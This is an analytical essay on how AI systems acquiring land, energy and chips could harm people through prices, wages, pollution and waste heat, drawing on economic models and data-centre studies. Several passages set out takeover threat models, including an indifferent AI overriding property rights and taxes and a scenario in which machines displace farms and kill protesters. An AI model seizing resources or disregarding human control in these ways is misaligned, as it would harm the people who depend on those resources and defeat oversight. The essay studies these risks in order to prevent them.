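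People who doubt that a superintelligence would deal with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that they are wrong about the reason. A colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day, and she guesses that it might work for $5. Based on how fast one species strips meat from a carcass, she estimates that such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria every day, for much less than a human cleaner would charge. Ants could also clean the inside of pipes or mend cracks in places people can't reach. People can't force ants to do most of these jobs.

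Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. An AI could easily do both with people. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of its way, which might take the AI fewer resources than killing them. She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to an AI than talking ants would be to people, but she expects people to have specialised uses for some time after AI becomes very powerful.

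Her argument is a good reason not to assume that power makes trade pointless. But much of the work on her list is useful to people because no machine can yet do it as cheaply. People also communicate with horses and dogs well enough to use their work, yet they mostly own these animals instead of bargaining with them. A builder who could talk to ants might give them a little sugar to leave before the bulldozers arrived, but the ants would still lose the ground they lived on.

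### An AI that cannot control its helpers

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests a reason for restraint unrelated to human labour. He uses an economic model called the jungle, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI stronger than every human takes all the resources if more resources always help it make more paperclips. But it starts out weak and must first find a way to become strong.

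Gans assumes that the best way to do this is to switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and, because its goal is power, would take everything for itself, so no paperclips would be made by the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem that humans face with AI, so it decides not to switch on the second AI. It may still use specialised research AIs, because Gans assumes that they do not gain power and that the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them.

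This argument, if it worked, would protect mines and farmland as well as finished goods, even if the AI had no use for human workers. But Gans recognises that it fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. An AI might also avoid the problem by running more copies of itself, if it could trust them to want the same thing. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the AI can control any helpers it creates.

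Gans concludes that an AI unable to seize resources would have to get them through voluntary trade, and so could not make people worse off. This doesn't follow, because a trade can raise prices for people who take no part in it. If a paperclip AI lawfully bought most of the world's zinc, the sellers would gain, but everyone else who needed zinc would pay more.

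## Who loses if AI buys up land, energy and chips lawfully?

If an AI bought land, energy and chips at the market price, their current owners would gain. People who live on wages and own little would lose, because they would have to bid against the AI for housing, food and electricity, and might be earning less as well. Companies building data centres for AI are already raising some of these prices in parts of the United States, though researchers disagree about how much more households have paid as a result.

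Price harm is common. If a company opens an office in a small town, its staff push up rents, which fall again once builders put up more houses. The harm lasts when people want a *fixed-supply resource*, one that nobody can produce more of, such as land or the sunlight reaching Earth.

### What machine workers do to wages

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, use a simple model of an economy in which machines can do any human job:

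Y = F(K, H + M)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and tools, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. The model adds *H* and *M* together, so an hour of machine work produces as much as an hour of human work. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so in a competitive market, wages and payments to the owners of capital add up to total output.

Suppose someone adds one more machine worker, and it earns exactly what it adds to output. Everyone else's total income is then unchanged. But labour is now less scarce relative to capital, so every worker's wage falls slightly and capital owners earn more. Their gain equals the existing workers' loss.

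The effect is easier to see with many machines. The table assumes that output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, so labour and capital owners each receive half of it.

| | Capital | Human + machine labour | Output | Wage per worker | All human wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 100 + 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 + 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
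| Capital catches up | 400 | 100 + 300 | 400 | 0.50 | 50 | 200 |

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, human wages halve when the machines arrive, even though output doubles. Wages recover once investors have built enough capital to go with the machines' extra labour. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that workers may end up no worse off if the economy can make more of everything it needs, although their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

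### When nobody can make more land

The recovery fails if production also needs land. Suppose landowners receive a fifth of output, and capital and labour two fifths each. If capital and labour both grow fourfold while the amount of land stays fixed, output grows only about threefold, wages fall by about a quarter and land rents triple. If capital and labour grow a hundredfold, wages fall by 60 per cent and rents rise fortyfold. Korinek and Stiglitz write that in the long run, the owners of whatever cannot be reproduced take all the rents.

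Workers could also lose as buyers. Even if wages held steady, richer people could outbid workers for homes near the centre of a city, and the workers would have to live further out and commute for longer.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks, which machines take over one by one, starting with those that need the least computing. Without a fixed-supply resource, wages can keep rising forever as long as enough tasks remain for people. The paper then adds a fixed quantity of "minerals or matter". Each new machine adds less to output because all the machines must share the same matter, so investors eventually stop adding them. Automation continues and overtakes investment, however many difficult tasks remain. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same task would earn.

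In the simulation, only a tenth of output goes to matter, yet wages peak after about ten years and human labour stops being scarce after about 25. The rare minerals in a chip count as fixed, but chips and chip factories don't, because people can build more of them, even if they are in short supply for some years.

This simulation leaves out better technology, which could offset the fall in wages. In the example where capital and labour grow fourfold, a one-off improvement that raised output from the same inputs by about a third would be enough. In a separate version of their model, Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise very fast if machines also automate research. They expect fixed resources to slow that growth eventually, but they did not model the two effects together.

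### The same machines under different owners

In these models, people own everything and machines are tools. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and AIs alike. Each kind of agent uses up resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies labour. They share a fixed-supply resource *T*, such as land or energy:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

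*L* is the number of humans (h) or machines (m), and *A* is how much work each one does. The exponent *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of *T*. Each agent also needs an amount *s* of goods to keep going, meaning food and shelter for a human and electricity and spare parts for a machine.

If people own all of *T* and the machines earn only their upkeep, people benefit from having machines once

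(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

This requires a machine to do sufficiently more work per unit of upkeep than a person does, at least a quarter more if *α* is one fifth. Better machines then support a larger human population, because people own *T* and collect all the rent on it. If the machines own *T* instead, even with the same technology, they collect the rent and people have only their wages.

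Korinek proves that as machines keep improving, the human population and the value of human labour both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep ownership of everything. The second is that AIs have no use for any of the fixed-supply resources that go into human food and other necessities. The third is that human labour remains essential for something the AIs need. The second condition is hard to meet because AIs use land and energy. The dispute over comparative advantage is about the third, which fails if machines can do every job.

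AIs also do not need human customers. Korinek's model includes an economy that functions with machines producing only for other machines.

At first, people might notice only the benefits. Korinek and Stiglitz expect early AIs to make many goods cheaper while competing mainly for things few people want for themselves, such as silicon. They expect competition for land and energy to come later, but they don't expect mass starvation. Instead, people might decide that housing and education cost too much for them to have enough children to replace themselves.

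### Working horses

Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901. They ploughed fields, hauled goods from railway stations and pulled cabs. By 1924, with engines doing more of this work, fewer than two million were left.

The horses could still do useful work, and a farmer with a tractor would have used one if it had been cheap enough to keep. But suppose a horse's work was worth $3 a day and its hay and oats cost $4. Its owner would lose a dollar every day he kept it, so he would sell it for slaughter or at least not breed another. A wage low enough to keep every horse in work would not have covered the cost of its feed.

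Wages could fall below the cost of food if machines lowered pay while competition for farmland raised food prices. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that employers could not fill jobs at such a wage, because workers would be too hungry to do them. The unemployed would then need support from the state or their families.

The main difference between people and horses is that people can own the resources they depend on. A person with a farm or a share in a power company would receive some of the rent that was pushing up his bills. People can also vote for a government that taxes landowners. The comparison with horses fits best for someone who has no property and lives under a government that no longer needs his taxes or fears his vote.

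### Do cheap goods always make land dearer?

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, disputes the common assumption that AI must drive up rents by making everything else cheap. In Song's model, people divide their resources between an automated good, land and everything else. The total rent on land is then

rent = (β / γ) × (total resources − spending on the automated good)

where *β* and *γ* measure how much people want land and everything else. If people want both equally and have 100 units of resources, spending 40 on the automated good leaves a rent of 60. Rent rises to 80 if that spending falls to 20, and drops to 40 if it grows to 60.

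Rents therefore rise only if AI reduces total spending on what it makes. If the price of software halves and people buy 50% more of it, they spend less on software and have more left to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on software and have less left for land.

The model also separates two kinds of scarce compute. If better technology keeps increasing the work a fixed stock of chips can do, and demand for that work is limited, the rent on the chips falls almost to zero. The rent persists if the chips set a hard limit on production and people still want more. Song's numbers are synthetic, so they illustrate the logic but are not forecasts.

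This is a good objection to the claim that land prices must rise wherever people have cheap AI. It is weaker against Korinek's worry, because in Song's model making the automated good takes no land and only people are buyers. An AI that wanted land for solar panels would bid for it directly, and might never have enough.

### One square kilometre of farmland

To show how much more a data centre could pay for land than a farmer, the table compares two uses of one square kilometre (100 hectares). For the farm, it assumes good land that yields 12 tonnes of maize per hectare. For the data centre, it assumes solar panels that cover a third of the ground, with gaps between the rows, and turn a fifth of the light into electricity. Sunlight is set at the world average of 185 watts per square metre, and the prices are round numbers that are roughly right for the United States.

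| | Maize | Solar power for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 1,200 tonnes | 108,000 megawatt-hours |
| Price | $170 a tonne | $50 a megawatt-hour |
| Yearly revenue | about $200,000 | about $5.4 million |
| What it supports | food for about 500 people | about 7,000 AI chips |

The figure of 500 people is based on the world average of a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. If people ate all the maize instead of feeding much of it to animals or making fuel from it, the field could supply enough calories for nearly 5,000.

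The solar farm brings in 27 times as much money, but most of it has to pay for the panels. At $1 per watt of peak output, including installation, they would cost $67 million. Paying that off over 25 years at 5 per cent interest takes $4.7 million a year, and upkeep might take another $1 million. The solar company would then make a small loss even if the land were free. If the panels cost half as much, it would have about $2 million a year left. A farmer might have $60,000 left after paying for seed, fertiliser and machinery. Automated factories would make panels cheaper, so a solar company that cannot afford the field now could become able to pay over thirty times as much for it as the farmer.

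The calculation leaves out batteries for the night, power lines, taxes, subsidies and the data centre itself. Including the batteries and lines would make the solar farm less attractive. But the data centre's operator might pay far more than $50, because doubling the price of electricity would raise the centre's total costs by only about 7 per cent. A family that heats its house with electricity could afford a much smaller increase.

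### Owners, tenants and taxes

The landowner in this example does well, because he could lease the field for more than he ever earned by farming it, and buy his food. A tenant farmer would lose his livelihood, and people who buy food would pay a little more. If only a few fields changed use, farmers elsewhere could make up the difference. If most fields did, even a large income might buy little food, because hardly anyone would be growing it.

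Owners who kept their land and lived on what it produced would escape the rise in prices. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that humanity could protect itself this way through a human "reservation", which would give people land and permanent energy rights that they could not sell. The ban on selling matters because people may be less patient than AIs, and an AI that could earn more from a field could outbid any human buyer. Even if every sale were voluntary, together the sales could leave the next generation with nothing to live on.

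Another remedy is to tax the rent and share the money. A tax on wages can discourage work and a tax on factories can discourage building, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Suppose the field's owner could get $2 million a year in rent from the solar company and the government took 90 per cent. He would keep $200,000, which he would still prefer to leasing the field to a farmer for $60,000 and keeping $6,000. The government would have $1.8 million, or $3,600 for each of the 500 people the field used to feed. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such taxes could leave everyone better off than before the machines arrived. Payments would have to rise with the price of land and energy, or they would gradually buy less.

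In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) think compute and robots will be the main bottleneck and their owners will eventually receive nearly all income. They therefore prefer to tax capital and share the proceeds, or to give everyone a share of the capital itself. The disagreement over whether to tax capital or land and energy is partly about timing, because the main shortage may shift from chips to land and energy as machines take over industry, and a tax on the wrong one would miss most of the income.

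Ownership is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient in the United States, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They also note that it makes no difference to a country's own people whether profits go to foreigners or to an AI that owns itself, because the money leaves in both cases unless the government can tax it.

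All these remedies depend on a government that is able and willing to collect the tax. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes how AIs can gain resources within the market, through higher productivity or greater patience, or outside it, through superior intelligence or brute force. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that their proposals assume AIs will not use their powers to cancel people's property rights. An AI that could ignore a land title could also ignore a tax bill. Even a government that could still collect the tax would live on rent, as the governments of oil states do, and would need its people's work less.

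### Who pays for today's data centres

In the current build-out, people at companies decide what to buy. Their purchases are still the best available evidence of the harm done by higher prices, because a large new customer affects a power market the same way whatever its motives.

According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), data centres used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier. The paper cites a projection of 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects 11.8 per cent. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI.

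The clearest effect is on wholesale prices, which electricity suppliers pay to power stations. In each hour, the most expensive station needed sets the price for all of them. A new data centre brings more expensive stations into use, which raises the price every station earns. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 per cent nationally by 2025, and by 15 per cent in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. About half of the extra money went to the owners of power stations that would have been running anyway.

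Many suppliers also pay power stations for promising to be available when demand is highest. The grid operator PJM, which serves 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., sets the price of these promises by auction. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year. It has been at or above $325 in the three auctions since, and would have gone higher without a price cap.

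Joseph Bowring, who heads the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the charges in the last four auctions. Much of this was for data centres that did not yet exist. In the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported, $6.2 billion of the cost came from unbuilt centres that might open by mid-2027. Customers would pay to reserve power for them even if some never opened. In November 2026, the monitor and state officials who represent customers asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

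The auction totals overstate what customers lose. PJM (2026) put the value of the July auction at $16.4 billion, but noted that suppliers with their own power stations or long-term contracts do not have to pay the auction price. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that bills in the region rose by about 20 per cent mainly because of how PJM designs its auction and predicts supply and demand, rather than because of data centres. Both explanations could be partly right, since a badly designed auction can turn a modest shortage into a very large payment.

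### Why studies of household bills disagree

A new customer can lower everyone else's bill, because much of the cost of electricity is for wires and equipment that are already there. Suppose a small grid costs $1,000 a year to maintain and sells 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, each needing 5 cents of fuel, so customers pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year. This raises the fuel cost to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour but spreads the $1,000 over more sales, so the price falls to 14.3 cents. But if the grid also has to spend $500 a year on new lines, the price rises to 18.5 cents.

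Watten and colleagues find that the first effect was larger between 2015 and 2024. They estimate that data centres lowered household electricity prices by about 6 per cent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states would be misleading. They instead used the length of highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, which helps predict where data centres went. They argue that highway length has no other link to electricity prices after accounting for population and the size of the economy. But it is a fairly weak predictor, and the highways may have influenced industry and settlement in ways that also affect the cost of power. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of new supply could reverse the result.

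Researchers at MIT came to the opposite conclusion for a similar period. Using utility records from 2010 through 2024, they estimated that data centres raised US household power rates by 2.1 per cent (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). The rise reached 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities, while customer-owned cooperatives showed no increase. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025, in which Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine also found an increase, but a small one. Data centres added about $1.70 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or 4 per cent of the total rise in household prices. The increase per unit was about three times as large for factories and other industrial customers.

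These studies contradict each other on the national average, but none suggests that data centres caused most of the recent rise in household bills. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, finds that average prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. They rose faster in 2025, for reasons that varied by region.

The effect could become much larger. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced for 2030, which together would need 38.9 gigawatts. Households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year. That would add $16.40 a month to the same household's bill, nearly ten times the increase that Rana and colleagues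 found. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new power lines.

If companies could build gas power stations beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents, but neighbours would be exposed to the fumes. If regulators exempted data centres from their share of the cost of power lines, it would rise to 1.87 cents. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) calculate in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* that data centres could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to national inflation in 2030.

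Regulators therefore have a lot of influence over who pays. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities competing for large technology companies can offer them discounts and recover the money from other customers. Several companies have promised to prevent this. Microsoft says it will seek rates that cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, and Anthropic says it will pay for grid upgrades and cover any price increases its data centres cause. EconoTimes notes that the companies have not published before-and-after household bills that would show whether the promises work.

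### Chips, farmland and local votes

AI companies have also pushed up the price of computer memory. Manufacturers moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI servers need, leaving less ordinary memory. In late 2025, many memory kits for home computers more than doubled in price within a few months. Micron, one of the three largest makers, announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so it could supply bigger customers. People buying computers and phones paid more, while memory makers reported record profits. The shortage should be temporary because manufacturers can build more factories, but that takes years.

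The division between owners and non-owners is clearest with land. Average American cropland cost a little under $6,000 an acre in 2025. In Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, data-centre developers have paid more than $2 million an acre. A farmer who owns land in the right place can retire by selling it. But farmers rent about two fifths of American farmland, and a tenant whose landlord sells gets nothing from the sale and loses the use of the land. Loudoun has also tried the tax remedy. It taxes data-centre equipment, and the money has helped it lower the tax rate on homes.

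So far, data centres take too little land to affect the supply of food. Suppose they used 17 per cent of American electricity in 2030, the top of the range that Watten and colleagues cite, and got all of it from solar farms like the one in the example. The panels would cover roughly 0.5 per cent of the country's cropland. If the data centres' demand for electricity then doubled every year, as it might in Binder's fully automated economy, the panels would cover all the cropland in about eight years.

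About 70 per cent of Americans already say they would oppose having a data centre built near them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of water use, air pollution and higher electricity bills.

A town that votes to keep out a data centre may still pay more for electricity because another town accepted it, without getting any of the tax revenue. Regions trade power with each other, and Kay, Reaser and Taylor found that this trade raises prices even in places with few data centres.

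## How could AI industry harm people without taking anything they own?

Industry can ruin people's habitat without touching them or their property, and people are much more vulnerable to this than to an AI using the matter in their bodies. In the best-known line about how an indifferent AI might harm people, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak reason to expect harm, because human bodies contain very little matter.

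The world's eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes. Earth's crust weighs roughly 70 billion times as much. Their bodies contain about 75 million tonnes of carbon, less than coal miners dig up in a week. Burning the bodies would release about as much energy as the world uses in two days.

The line makes more sense in its original setting, where Yudkowsky was describing an AI with machines that could rearrange matter throughout the solar system. People would die because the AI would rearrange everything, including them. Caplan (2016), an economist, quotes a later version in which leaving you alive is an opportunity cost, meaning whatever the AI gives up by not using your atoms for something else. The AI would give up almost nothing by sparing only your body, but much more by sparing the land, sunlight and cool air that keep you alive. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking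 that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

### The land behind a hundred watts

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so humanity needs about 800 gigawatts of food energy, only 4 per cent of the energy the world uses. But growing that food takes a lot of land, because crops are very poor at capturing sunlight. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, or a fifth of a hectare per person, and receives some 3 million gigawatts of sunlight. People eat about 0.03 per cent of that energy. Pasture covers about twice as much land as crops, and farming as a whole occupies roughly a third of all land.

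If solar farms covered all the world's cropland, with panels over a third of the ground, they would supply about 200 terawatts of electricity, ten times the world's present energy use.

An AI could also burn plants for energy. In the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He warned that he had not checked the figure for years, but it is about right. Land plants contain roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or 3 kilograms per square metre of land. Burning them would release about 115 million joules per square metre, about seven times the 16 million that a day's sunlight brings. The ratio would be several times higher in a rainforest and much lower in a field.

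The fuel could be burned only once, though. All the plants on land contain about as much energy as the world now uses in 27 years, and an industry that used energy sixty times as fast would burn through them in under six months. Burning them would also raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half. An AI in a great hurry might want that extra energy, but one that planned to stay would get far more from the sunlight.

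### How much heat can Earth take?

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. A chip turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a more efficient chip does more calculation with the same electricity but releases just as much heat. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Sunlight sets the scale. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, puts the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth reflects 29.3 per cent of it, and the rest is spread over a surface four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun:

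1,360 × (1 − 0.293) / 4 ≈ 240 watts per square metre

One per cent of the heat Earth absorbs is 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1,200 terawatts over the whole planet. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the world's current energy use as 633 billion billion joules a year, which is about 20 terawatts. Energy use would have to grow sixtyfold, or double about six times, to add 1 per cent to the heat Earth absorbs.

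Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming. If *q* is the added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight and T₀ is the average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C), then

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

The power of one quarter appears because a warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With *q* at 0.01, the warming is about 0.7°C. This estimate is probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by nearly 2°C.

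Waste heat is a minor problem today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. An AI industry that burned coal and gas would do most of its damage through carbon dioxide, long before its heat mattered. Waste heat still matters because industry would go on producing it after ending all carbon emissions.

Each further doubling of waste heat would do as much damage as all the earlier ones. The worst outcome is a runaway greenhouse, in which water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans eventually boil away. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that some climate models reach this point with 10 per cent more sunlight and others only with more than 21 per cent. If waste heat acts like sunlight, the threshold is nine or ten doublings from today, but only three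 or four from the point where waste heat equals 1 per cent of sunlight.

Solar power avoids part of the problem, because the sunlight would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls it thermodynamically safe, unlike fossil and nuclear power, which release stored energy as heat. Balbi and Lingam show that this is too generous, because solar panels are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If dry ground reflects 30 per cent of the light and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra 20 per cent, which is as much energy as a typical panel delivers as electricity. There would be more extra heat on pale sand and hardly any over dark forest, so an AI that put its panels in deserts to spare farmland might warm the planet more. The effect on the climate also depends on clouds and on how panels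 change the local air, which can make an area cooler or warmer.

### How soon six doublings could come

At Murphy's growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, six doublings take about 180 years. He calculates that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, and uses this absurd result to argue that growth must stop well before then.

Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could bring such limits much closer. They calculate that if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. That is too long for this growth rate, because they leave out the greenhouse effect and so require waste heat equal to about three and a half times the sunlight Earth absorbs. With Abbot and Malani's thresholds, the same growth would start a runaway greenhouse in 43 to 48 years. However, the growth rate itself makes these times too short, because 15 per cent is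 the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5 per cent of the world total in 2024. At that rate, AI would need decades to use as much energy as everything else does now.

Factories that build factories could grow much faster, doubling about once a year by Binder's estimate. *The industrial explosion* gets a similar figure by comparing the value American manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and machines, assuming the factories run day and night under AI control. If Binder is right about the slow start, the first two doublings of electricity generation would take about six years. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so reaching 1,200 would take between eight and nine doublings. If every doubling after the second took a year, that would be about 12 years from the start of the boom. This assumes no other obstacles, such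 as a chip shortage or a government refusing permission.

### Fumes, cooling water and shade

AI industry can harm people through pollution without growing any further. In Memphis, xAI powered its first large data centre partly with gas turbines that had no air permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. The county later granted a permit for 15 of them. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which make asthma worse. Unlike a factory with human workers, a factory run by robots doesn't have to keep its own air breathable, and it has no workers living nearby with a reason to complain about its emissions.

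Cooling water would become a problem early too. Removing one gigawatt of heat takes about 25 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. At that rate, all the world's rivers could absorb only about 50 terawatts. Industry would have to use the sea, and 1,200 terawatts would need a flow about as large as the Gulf Stream off Florida. Warm water holds less oxygen, and many fish cannot survive a rise of a few degrees. Coastal heating could wreck fisheries before the average ocean temperature changed much.

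In a more dramatic example from Soares, an AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all its light, and Earth freezes. This is a real possibility for an AI with nearly unlimited technology, but energy use would have to double about 44 times from its present level to match the Sun's whole output. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the risk of by-products from rapid industrial growth ruining the climate was "much more important" and easier to believe. He thought an AI could avoid this damage by giving up a minuscule amount of resources. The arithmetic supports his view that climate damage would come before a Dyson sphere, at least for industry on Earth.

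An AI could shade Earth sooner if it built its solar collectors directly between Earth and the Sun. About 1.3 million square kilometres of collectors there would block 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight. At today's efficiency they would supply around 350 terawatts, a little over four doublings from now. Collectors almost anywhere else in space would cast no shadow on Earth.

The table lists these harms in the order a growing industry would cause them if nobody prevented it. The solar farms are the same as before, with panels covering a third of the ground.

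| Doublings from today | Energy use | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 terawatts | Fumes near power stations and factories; warming from carbon dioxide |
| 1 to 2 | 50 terawatts | Waste heat could warm every river by 10°C |
| 3 to 4 | 200 terawatts | Solar farms could fill all cropland |
| 6 | 1,200 terawatts | Waste heat warms the planet by 0.7 to 2°C |
| 6 to 7 | 1,800 terawatts | Solar farms could fill all land |
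| 9 to 10 | 12,000 to 26,000 terawatts | Runaway greenhouse |
| 44 | The Sun's whole output | Earth freezes |

An industry on Earth that relied on solar power would run out of land before it boiled the oceans. To use more energy than that, it would need nuclear power or energy beamed down from space. If fusion worked, fuel would not be the limit. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the total deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans, there is enough to supply 12,000 terawatts for some 40 million years.

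Heat would also keep data centres and power stations from covering the Earth's entire surface. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever once thought it fairly likely that they would do so before long, according to a passage from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) that Stairs quotes. If every four square kilometres of land held a gigawatt of computing, the heat would equal about 30 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, well into the range where models predict a runaway greenhouse. That would cause problems for machines as well as people, so even an AI with no interest in human life would have a reason to stop building at some point. But it could stop too late for people, who could not survive anywhere near the 70°C at which many chips can run.

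### A machine economy without farms

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people could lose their food supply without anyone intending to kill them. In this scenario, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People grow fond of the robots, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon make and buy most of what the economy produces. AI politicians hold office. A few people still own robots, but the rest have almost no income and are a minority of voters.

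In more and more regions, it then becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure than to grow food. There is more pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects.

The story's dates look too early. In it, robots make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as something to prevent, and do not claim it is inevitable.

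This scenario also depends on people being poor. As farms closed, food would become scarce and its price would rise, which would normally bring farmers back. That cannot happen if hungry people have no money. The scenario therefore requires people to lose their incomes and governments to stop protecting them at the same time. If people kept the rent from land and energy, they could pay farmers to keep farming.

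The violence at the end also affects the outcome, because the machines attack people who try to regain control, and a hungry majority might otherwise have succeeded. But the loss of farmland requires no crime, since every owner could sell willingly and at a good price.

### Why owning a farm would not save the farmer

A farmer who refused to sell his land could still lose his harvest to heat or smoke from AI industry, even if no one set foot on his property. Property law deals well with people who take things from their owners, and in most countries it also lets a farmer sue a neighbour whose fumes damage his crops. It offers much less protection when the harm comes from many scattered sources.

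One data centre that uses a gigawatt warms the planet by around a millionth of a degree, so no court would find that it ruined anyone's wheat crop. It takes more than a million such sites to add 1 per cent to the heat Earth absorbs, and each operator could truthfully say that shutting down their own site would make no noticeable difference. The heat also spreads through air and sea that nobody owns, so often no owner can object until the damage reaches private land.

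Climate lawsuits show how hard it is to win compensation for this kind of harm. In 2008 the Alaskan village of Kivalina, which was losing its shoreline as the sea ice melted, sued two dozen energy companies for the cost of moving. A federal court dismissed the case the next year, partly because the villagers could not trace their loss to those companies. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the power company RWE in Germany for about half of one per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a melting glacier, matching its share of the world's industrial emissions. In 2025 the court held that a large emitter could in principle be liable, but ruled against him because it thought a flood was too unlikely to reach his house.

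The German ruling suggests that courts could adapt. But it took almost ten years, and money does little to make up for a lost harvest if there is no other food to buy.

### Pricing, engineering and enforcement

Economists' standard remedy for side-effect harm is to charge whoever causes it. A tax on each joule of waste heat would make operators weigh the damage against the value of the computing. Governments could also cap the total heat and auction permits. Measuring the heat would be fairly easy, because a gigawatt site is hard to hide from an infrared satellite camera.

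Abbot and Malani are optimistic that growth and a habitable planet can coexist. They start from an identity:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

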